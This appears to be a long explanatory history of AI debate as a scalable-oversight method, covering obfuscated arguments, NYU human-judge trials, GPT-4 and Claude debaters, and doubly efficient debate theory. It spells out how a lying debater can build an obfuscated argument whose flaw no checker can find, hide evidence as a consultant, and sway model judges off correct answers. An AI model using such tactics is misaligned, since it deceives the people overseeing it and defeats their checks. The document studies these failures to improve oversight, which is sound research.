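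They also had to change the scoring for claims about probability. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100 the claim turns out to be true, and the liar's figure looks better. Rewarding only wins would therefore teach debaters to exaggerate. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater in each of those 98 cases but loses 5.3 in each of the other two, and ends up about 8.6 points behind overall.

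### An error that neither side can find

In 2019 Barnes had already found a flaw she couldn't fix. She was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion implied that a perpetual motion machine was possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

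By December 2020 she and Christiano had concluded that a liar can often construct such a case deliberately. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the flaw.

Their recipe starts with a false claim, F. The liar picks a related statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and rests the case on two steps, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of these steps is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither debater knows which. To defend "A is true", the liar picks another such statement, B, and offers two new steps, "if B is true, then A is true" and "if the previous step is true, then A is true". If A is true, both new steps are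 true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The liar can defend any step this way, so that a true step always rests on two true ones, and a false step on one true and one false.

After ten rounds of this, the case depends on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to about 10%, and the judge would need to check 512 for an even chance.

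Debate was supposed to make this search unnecessary. In the game of counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's false number, so he could lead the judge to it in seven splits. Here he has to guess at every split, and one wrong guess takes the debate into a part of the argument where everything is true. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is again 1 in 1,024. He can honestly say only that there is an error somewhere and that any particular step is 99.9% likely to be correct. Alice can reply that such a capable opponent would surely have found any error.

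The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments. Suppose Alice is honest and all 1,024 of her steps are true. Bob, now the liar, can still claim that there is an error but that he doesn't know where it is. The judge hears almost the same exchange as before and finds nothing wrong with the steps she checks. If she trusts every argument in which nobody can find an error, she will accept false ones; otherwise, she will reject true ones.

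The judge's own mistakes make the problem worse. If she wrongly rejects 1% of true steps, she would reject about ten of the 1,024, although only one is false. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. To favour the honest side on a single step, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

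Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published the factors. A liar claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. An honest debater who could reliably tell which half of the claim was wrong could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater can explain that factoring is notoriously hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. But they saw no comparable warning sign in the obfuscated arguments about physics.

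An expert might still sense that an argument was contrived, and a reader suggested that the honest debater should then start a debate about whether it was. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the expert's suspicion might come from having solved hundreds of physics problems, which is not a reason a judge can check.

The evidence for the flaw is suggestive but not conclusive. Barnes and Christiano believed that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but Barnes told AXRP that they hadn't demonstrated this robustly. They had written some of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

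Barnes's experiments were only part of how the flaw was found, although Irving said in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it "was found first in empirics". Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. Irving discussed a version of it in his April 2019 talk, again using the example of black swans. If Bob looks for one and doesn't find it, how much that proves depends on how good he is at looking. The new finding from the experiments was that a liar could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

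### What was left of the 2018 argument

The theorem that Irving and colleagues relied on assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real ones. Researchers hoped that a trained system would learn shortcuts for finding the bad branch of an argument far too large to write out. An obfuscated argument is built so that those shortcuts don't help.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with their own limited computing power. In complexity-theory terms, this reduces debate from NEXP to MA. In MA, a class much like NP, one side writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it quickly using random choices. In the 2018 analogy, a judge could already solve NP problems with a single debater, so in the worst case the opponent adds very little.

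Debate could still help with arguments that are too long for a person to search but short enough for the debaters. It could also work where a false conclusion would require many errors. If at least 100 of the 1,024 steps had to be false, a judge who checked 30 at random would find an error about 95% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough. An expert, or an AI system that has learned from millions of examples, may be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step.

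The same problem affects iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up a hard question that includes parts the model can't answer. Barnes pointed out in reply to a reader that one can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the entire tree of subquestions.

Irving extends the worry to every form of scalable oversight, including constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers using a list of written principles. He told 80,000 Hours that a model may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it. If the evidence against it should decide the question, a supervisor who relies on the model will be misled. He thought there was "a pretty good shot" of running into this problem once AI systems become too capable for people to supervise reliably, though he didn't consider it certain. Theorists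 have proposed partial answers since 2023, but in 2026 he still saw no good solution.

### The team disperses

Barnes and Christiano published their update on 23 December 2020. Six days later, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with several colleagues. The project became Anthropic, and Askell joined it in 2021. By April of that year, Christiano had also left and was setting up the Alignment Research Center. Barnes was still at OpenAI but told AXRP that she no longer worked on debate. She later founded METR.

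Irving had moved to DeepMind. He had started the work that led to the originators' most important finding about debate after 2018, and he was one of the four main researchers on the 2019 experiments. But Barnes and Christiano ran the project that led to the December 2020 update, and they thank him only for comments and conversations.

At the end of 2020, debate had detailed rules, but none of them fixed a serious flaw. Barnes thought the flaw made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", and that debate would need another technique alongside it. Christiano was working on one, called imitative generalisation, for knowledge that a model picks up from patterns in data and can't justify step by step. Debate still had supporters outside OpenAI's team. Ngo (2021) made the case for it in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, three weeks after the update appeared.

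Irving also kept working on debate. By mid-2022 he led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, where he had helped build GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources. He saw this as a component of debate, because an argument has to end in facts that the judge can check, and quotations provide more of them. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he said that he still hadn't built the full system for long debates over many rounds, and that it was mostly uncertain whether it would work.

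## Do debates help human judges? Trials from 2022 to 2026

Samuel Bowman's language model research group at New York University ran the next experiments with human judges. None of the originators co-wrote the group's debate papers, but Irving, Christiano and Barnes commented on a draft of the main one. Bowman also worked with colleagues at Amodei's company, Anthropic.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to other safety researchers, Bowman (2023) called his agenda a "fork" of an older series of ideas. Programmers use the word for a copy of a project that somebody develops in a new direction. He traced the ideas mainly to the 2018 paper, but also to later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and said his group owed them all "a big debt".

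The biggest change was in what a judge needs before believing a debater. In the 2018 game, the judge believes a claim because the opponent could have refuted it and didn't. Bowman wanted judges to commit only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument for one side. If one debater argues better but leaves the case incomplete, the judge should stay at 50-50. He accepted that many debates might then end without a clear verdict, as long as the clear verdicts were right. He also dropped the fixed rounds of the OpenAI physics debates and let the debaters and the judge talk freely.

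A judge who may decline to decide is harder to fool with an obfuscated argument. But the original proposal was meant to handle answers whose full justification is too large for anyone to read, and Bowman's version can't do that. If even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a human judge, he said, "we're stuck". He also worried about blind spots, kinds of argument that people keep misjudging even after repeated correction. He knew of little evidence on how common they are.

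### A story that the judge can't read

Bowman's group took its questions from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a dataset it had already built. The questions are multiple-choice and cover texts that take roughly 20 to 45 minutes to read. To find the hard ones, the group gave some people 45 seconds with the text and others unlimited time. The debate experiments used questions that most of the time-limited readers got wrong and all of the readers with unlimited time got right.

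The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters choose to quote. Suppose the question is why an engineer refuses to board a ship. One debater says she is afraid and quotes a line in which her hands shake. The other quotes the next line, in which the ship's doctor tells her she has a fever. Both quotations are accurate, but the first alone would have misled the judge.

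The hidden story stands in for what a future AI system might know that its supervisor doesn't. Fiction works well because general knowledge doesn't help judges answer the questions. In the main NYU experiment, judges began with odds between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Short stories are also easier to use than specialist subjects, because anyone can become an expert on a story in an afternoon, while real experts are scarce and the questions in their fields often have no agreed answer.

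But, as in the digit experiment, the judge lacks only information. Bowman pointed out that if a debate ran long enough, the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe hiding a text from the judge as a limited stand-in for superior ability, because they expect advanced AI systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. Bowman's colleague David Rein led work on GPQA, a harder set of questions that require doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. In 2023, language models were too weak to debate these questions.

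### Two failures and a success

Alicia Parrish led the group's first two debate trials, both published in 2022, as *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In the single-turn trial, judges read one argument for each of two answers. The two-turn trial added one round of refutation. The judges could also look through the story for 90 seconds. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either trial.

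Michael and colleagues tried again between February and August 2023. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters.

The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge and debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and saw the two speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. In the consultancy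 condition, the single expert had twice as much space.

Judges earned a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. Before that deduction, a judge who ends at 90% on the right answer loses about 0.15 points, one who stays at 50% loses 1, and one who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses 6.6. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping once they expect to learn little more. Pay didn't depend on the score, so the incentive was a place on a leaderboard.

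Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in place of the human experts.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

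When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the debates were only 68% as long. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5% because some questions were arguable. Human debates were the only setting in which judges scored better on average than they would have by declaring 50-50 at the start and ending the session. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 points of the loss in human consultancies, and the rest comes from judges who were unsure or confidently wrong. Bowman said that even in debates, after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

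The judges' errors support the theory better than the overall results do. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. The most common fault in failed debates, at 46%, was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. In a third of failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. Better debaters and stricter rules could reduce both faults, but a more skilful consultant would be better at hiding evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems improve.

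Their comparison between GPT-4 and people suggests the same, since judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies when the more skilled human experts replaced GPT-4. But the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either human condition. GPT-4 was also so bad at deceiving judges that they were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Its training to be honest and helpful may partly explain why it seemed harmless as a consultant.

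### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues list three differences that could explain why their debates helped and Parrish's didn't. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, which made lying riskier. Their judges could ask questions, and they couldn't open the story at all.

The last difference makes the two sets of results hard to compare. A judge who has skimmed the story may reasonably trust what they read over the word of two strangers, one of whom is lying, whereas a judge who has seen nothing starts at 50% and can gain from almost any genuine quotation. So Parrish's trials tested whether arguments add anything to a quick look at the evidence, while the later one tested which kind of argument works better when the judge can't see the text. The NYU group argues that hiding the text completely better models an AI system that knows far more than its supervisor. This seems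 right for some future tasks, but a supervisor will often be able to inspect at least part of the work. Since all three features changed together, these trials can't show which one mattered.

The positive result is also less certain than 154 debates might suggest. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 25 tries. Judges made only about 25 mistakes in each human condition, so the percentages for the causes of error are based on very few cases. The same 19 people produced all the sessions, often several on one story, but the main statistical test treats each session as independent. The team thought of the consultancy condition only in June, four months after the debates had begun. By then, some of the participants were different and others had more practice. Partial checks for these problems supported the result.

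Obfuscated arguments, the flaw that had stopped the OpenAI project, caused no serious trouble in the NYU debates. This is only weakly reassuring, because a few well-chosen sentences could usually settle the question. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. The NYU debates were also less strict about lies than the 2018 rules. Judges could forgive a false statement, since honest debaters sometimes misread the story and at least one lied on purpose, expecting it to help.

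*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later supported the basic finding on hidden stories, using language models as the debaters. Its human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) continues research on where such formats fail.

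### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have opinions on many real questions, unlike on a science fiction story they haven't read, and belief bias, one of the originators' worries in 2018, could then defeat a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and had them assess the claims after talking to either two AI advisers on opposite sides or just one. All the advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. No text was hidden from the judges, who had probably heard many of the arguments before.

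Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. On COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage was 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% among sceptics. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that debate works best for people who were already right. Mainstream judges had also done somewhat worse than sceptics with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. With two advisers, the groups were about equally accurate. Debate probably helped because debaters confronted judges with conflicting evidence more often than consultants did, in at least 67% of claims compared with 43% to 56%.

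The team then replaced the judges with GPT-4o. When they gave it a persona that matched a participant's background and beliefs, it judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the participants themselves. This suggested that a model given a biased human's persona might judge better than either the human or the plain model.

The largest of these trials, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), recruited 507 English speakers online. The researchers were based mostly in Argentina and Europe, and none belonged to the team that proposed debate in 2018. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft, instead of controversies.

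About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research but gave up because the idea wasn't viable. After choosing, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, or questioned a single copy, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

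| What the participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The headline result is a statistically significant rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate to 53 after it. But this group started unusually low. Guessing would average 50%, so part of the improvement could be a return to normal, and with only 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups in the bottom rows also read a debate on the question they had to answer, and they improved by 11 points and 4 points. The average gain over all three groups is about 10 points. This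 makes it more credible that debates help, but a gain as large as the first group's 16 points is less credible.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the topic or had only picked a winner. Those who answered a related question, such as one about a later supersonic accident, did about as well as those who answered the original one, but their result could have been due to chance. Among people who rated their confidence in their final answer at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. A developer could therefore keep only the confident verdicts, but that would mean discarding most verdicts.

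### Juries and model judges

Theorists had suggested juries as a protection against judges' systematic errors. Carro and colleagues tried several kinds and found that discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. After discussion with two AI models, accuracy rose slightly to 57.1%, but the rise could be due to chance.

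Combining judges' answers by vote did better. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1%, and a vote weighted by each judge's stated confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. The researchers formed these panels afterwards from answers that judges had given individually. The gain from voting is roughly what one would expect, since three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority 65% of the time. But the gain depends on judges making independent errors, so adding judges would help little if a debater found a trick that worked on nearly everybody.

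The team repeated the experiment with language models as judges, collecting more than 75,000 decisions, and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had probably seen the facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. When the questions are about a story hidden from the judge, by contrast, a model starts near 50% and can learn much more from a debate.

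Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold true or false beliefs. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The instructions asked the model both to keep its assigned view and to change its mind for a good enough reason, so the result may reflect how it follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments. Even so, the result is a reason to be less optimistic about personas in the trial by Rahman and colleagues.

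In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those in a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical copies may challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is indirect, because the judges were talking among themselves and had no incentive to expose a falsehood. Still, it points to a practical risk for developers who plan to use several copies of one model as a jury.

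### Whether a consultant is the right opponent

Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparisons in which it outperformed consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that assigning the answers can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. *Confirmation bias (2025)*, a paper on oversight methods, treats ordinary consultancy as something that can lead judges to trust a machine too readily.

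The NYU figures show how much the choice matters. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time, and overall accuracy was 74%, so honest consultants must have convinced their judges about 88% of the time. If judges behaved the same way with an ordinary model that argued for the right answer nine times out of ten, they would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates. A judge who accepted whatever the model said would be right 90% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone using a finished AI system is usually in the consultancy position, with one model's answer to accept or reject. That person would want to know whether debate beats simply trusting a good model, and showing that debate beats consultancy doesn't answer that question.

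The harsh comparison makes more sense for training, where the danger is that the reward will teach the model to deceive. The comparison should therefore measure how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the truth. With the NYU judges, an honest consultant would win about 88% of verdicts and a dishonest one 40%, an advantage of 48 points for honesty. In the debates, the honest side won 84% and the dishonest side 16%, an advantage of 68 points. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods of oversight, and propose comparing methods by how strongly they favour truth-telling over deception. By that standard, debate did better than consultancy at NYU, although the participants were people competing on a leaderboard, and nobody trained a model on the judges' verdicts.

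The trials also simplified debate by assigning the debaters their sides instead of letting them choose, so one of the two answers was always right, and the judge knew it. This made accuracy easy to measure, but it also meant the judge could prove one answer by finding a fatal flaw in the other, which doesn't work for real questions without that guarantee. A model working on an unsolved problem may produce two wrong answers, and a judge who picks the better-argued one would then reward a mistake. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that researchers had hardly explored how a judge should choose between two wrong answers in a way that still pushes the model towards the truth.

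## Doubly efficient debate, 2023

The trials with human judges did not advance the theory of debate beyond where Barnes and Christiano had left it in December 2020. The 2018 theorem gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, so it would hold even for a debate that can be won honestly only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model could do. In November 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which proves a version of the theorem for honest debaters with limited computing power. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

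### Why one prover is not enough

Complexity theorists had studied a similar situation since 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of some statement by answering the verifier's questions. Adi Shamir proved that a single prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class for which Irving and colleagues had used two debaters. His result raises the question of why debate needs a second debater.

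Shamir's method turns the statement into a claim about polynomials, which the verifier can test at random points. A false claim about a polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so a random test is very likely to expose it. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a lawyer deciding whether a contract clause is fair. The lawyer is what theorists call an oracle, a component that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. Shamir's theorem is false for some computations that consult an oracle. The result still holds with two competing debaters, because the opponent finds the error and the judge doesn't need algebra to do so.

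The idea of limiting the prover also came from this field. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating Computation*, considered a client who hands a computation to a server and wants to check the result without repeating the work. They required that an honest server need only polynomial time, which made it a "muggle", and that the client need little more time than it takes to read the input. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) came closer to debate, because the client gives the computation to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs that didn't require human judgment, and ran it on cloud servers.

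### Two kinds of efficiency

In the DeepMind model, a task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others need a yes-or-no answer from the human-judgement oracle, which stands for a person. In the worst case, almost every step needs such an answer, so supervising the task directly could take about T human judgements.

Alice argues that the instructions lead to the answer yes, and Bob argues that they lead to no. Both may consult the oracle as often as they like, because a capable model can predict what people would say about most things. They don't have to report these predictions truthfully. When the judge consults the oracle, a person has to answer, and only these questions count towards the amount of human supervision.

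"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. The honest debater must be able to win with little more computation than the task requires. The judge must need few human judgements, ideally the same number however long the task is. The dishonest debater has no limit on computation. A protocol that meets these conditions makes precise the slogan that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

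The formal definition uses two probabilities, c and s, with c above one half and s below it. If the correct answer is yes and Alice plays honestly, the judge must say yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no and Bob plays honestly, the judge must say yes with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. When people's judgements never vary, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

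### One judgement out of a thousand

The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose there are 1,000 studies. The instructions are to discard every study with a clear methodological flaw and to answer yes if most of the rest found a benefit. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. If each decision takes half an hour, a person would need 500 hours to supervise the review directly. Suppose also that 400 of the studies have no clear flaw, and that 180 of these found a benefit while 220 did not, so the correct answer is no.

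The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the entire review, with her decision on every study and every line of the count.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

Alice has to misjudge at least 41 studies to reach the answer "yes" with correct arithmetic. For example, she could discard 41 sound studies that found no benefit, which would leave 180 that found a benefit and 179 that did not. Bob has carried out the same instructions, so he only has to compare the two reviews. He names study 612, a person spends half an hour reading it, and Alice loses the debate. A judge who picked one study at random would have about a 4% chance of picking one of the 41.

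If Alice is honest and Bob is lying, Bob still has to name a step as wrong. Every step is correct, so he loses. He can't just say there must be a mistake somewhere, as the liar could in the debates that Barnes and Christiano analysed. Honest debaters never need to say that here, because they can do the whole task and always know where any mistake is.

Because the judge hasn't read the rest of the review, Alice seems able to hide a mistake. Suppose her count goes wrong at study 612, where she adds one to 212 and writes 214. Bob points this out. If the judge asks Alice for the total after study 611, she can say 213, which makes the addition look right and moves the error to an earlier line that nobody will check.

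Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues had invented to deal with ambiguous words, closes this gap. The judge asks a copy of Alice that hasn't heard Bob's objection and so can't choose a number to suit it. The copy's answers to all possible questions make up one fixed review, and a false review must contain a false step. With a language model, the developers don't need a second copy, because they can delete the later messages from the model's context and ask again.

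Debate can also work without cross-examination by using the halving method from 2018. The drawback is that the judge has to look at a complete snapshot of the working memory in every round. The main theorems compare as follows, where S is the amount of memory the task needs, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors in judgement:

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
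|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | Unlimited | Polynomial | Up to a polynomial in T |
| Fixed judgements, halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed judgements, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying judgements, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The letter O means "grows no faster than, apart from a constant factor", so O(1) is a fixed number, which is at most one with fixed judgements and cross-examination. The logarithm appears because the debaters have to keep track of their place among T steps. It adds little, since it only doubles when T goes from a thousand to a million.

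The same protocol works when nobody has supplied the instructions. Alice first proposes her own plan and justifies each part. The task is then to check the justification and carry out the plan, and Bob can object to any step of either. This covers the problems whose solutions a person could verify with enough time, the equivalent of NP for a judge who consults an oracle. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debate between limited debaters could reliably settle little more than this. The 2023 theorems reduce the judge's work from reading a complete proof to checking one step of it, but they don't enlarge this class of problems.

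*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later used the same trick to count how much of a debate the judge must read. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge can decide by reading 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob disputes and three to check it. That result goes back to assuming all-powerful debaters.

### When people disagree

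People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear, and the same person may answer differently on another day. So the DeepMind team also studied an oracle that answers yes with some probability, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person.

Alice now has to state a probability at each step, for example that three quarters of people would call study 612 clearly flawed. The review still needs a definite entry, so someone must draw one at random, and neither debater can be trusted to do it. The 2018 proposal left this problem open.

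To solve this, both debaters contribute to the random number. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each name a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. If they name 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24. That is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed". The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares their answers with Alice's probability.

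Bob can't object to an error too small for the judge to measure, and a liar could make such an error at every step. The theorem therefore needs a stability condition, called a Lipschitz condition. A task is K-Lipschitz if replacing one oracle with another always changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times δ, where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes to the same question. With K = 2, an error of one percentage point in every judgement changes that probability by less than two points.

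The paper contrasts an average with a parity check. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yes answers moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a single mistake changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so that result is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that it is hardly meaningful to ask for such a result when the inputs are human opinions. That seems fair for a survey, but less so for laws and contracts, their other example, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions.

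Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable, and a majority of 101 independent debates would favour the honest side about 98% of the time. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

The constant is enormous, though. For K = 1, the paper's protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step to detect an error of a fraction of a percentage point. It would be far less work for people to review the 1,000 studies themselves. Nobody would run a debate this way, and about 100 people are enough to estimate a share to within ten percentage points. But the proof doesn't cover such a relaxed version, so for tasks of ordinary length it offers a design and a reason for optimism more than a guarantee.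 The team also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different constants.

### Whether the opponent is worth having

Kalai, who had helped found the study of doubly efficient proofs, and two MIT colleagues asked whether the second debater was necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The capability objection is weaker against doubly efficient debate than against the 2018 version, since the honest strategy beats even a far more powerful liar. The truthfulness objection is harder to dismiss, because the theorems prove that there is an honest strategy that requires little computation and earns more reward than lying, but training still has to find it.

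Their alternative, in which a verifier spot-checks a single prover, works when getting a small fraction of the human judgements wrong would not change the result. The caffeine review is such a case. Alice needed 41 false decisions, so a judge who checked 100 studies at random would catch her more than 98% of the time without Bob's help. Bob reduces the number of checks from about 100 to one, which is useful but not essential.

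An opponent matters much more when one wrong judgement can change the answer, because random checks would probably miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle every computation of this kind. Their own method is also limited in practice because it needs the entire computation laid out as a fixed circuit at the start, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Debaters can instead break down a claim as they go.

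### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write down every step in a form that a person could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain that a model that writes software would have to document how and why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original game, debaters needed to expand only the part in dispute.

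Such a document is not feasible when a model knows the answer only from patterns in its training data. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post of June 2024, Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the reply that human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so in principle one can translate between them with only a polynomial increase in length. But they concede that even a polynomial increase can be too large to be practical. If the length is squared, for example, a million steps become a trillion.

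They therefore tried to bring back the shortcut. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could instead write only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and explain that one, for a total of 2,000. This works if Bob knows which step is false. But if Alice includes questions that neither of them can answer, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns, because Bob doesn't know which step to choose and would have to go through the full million.

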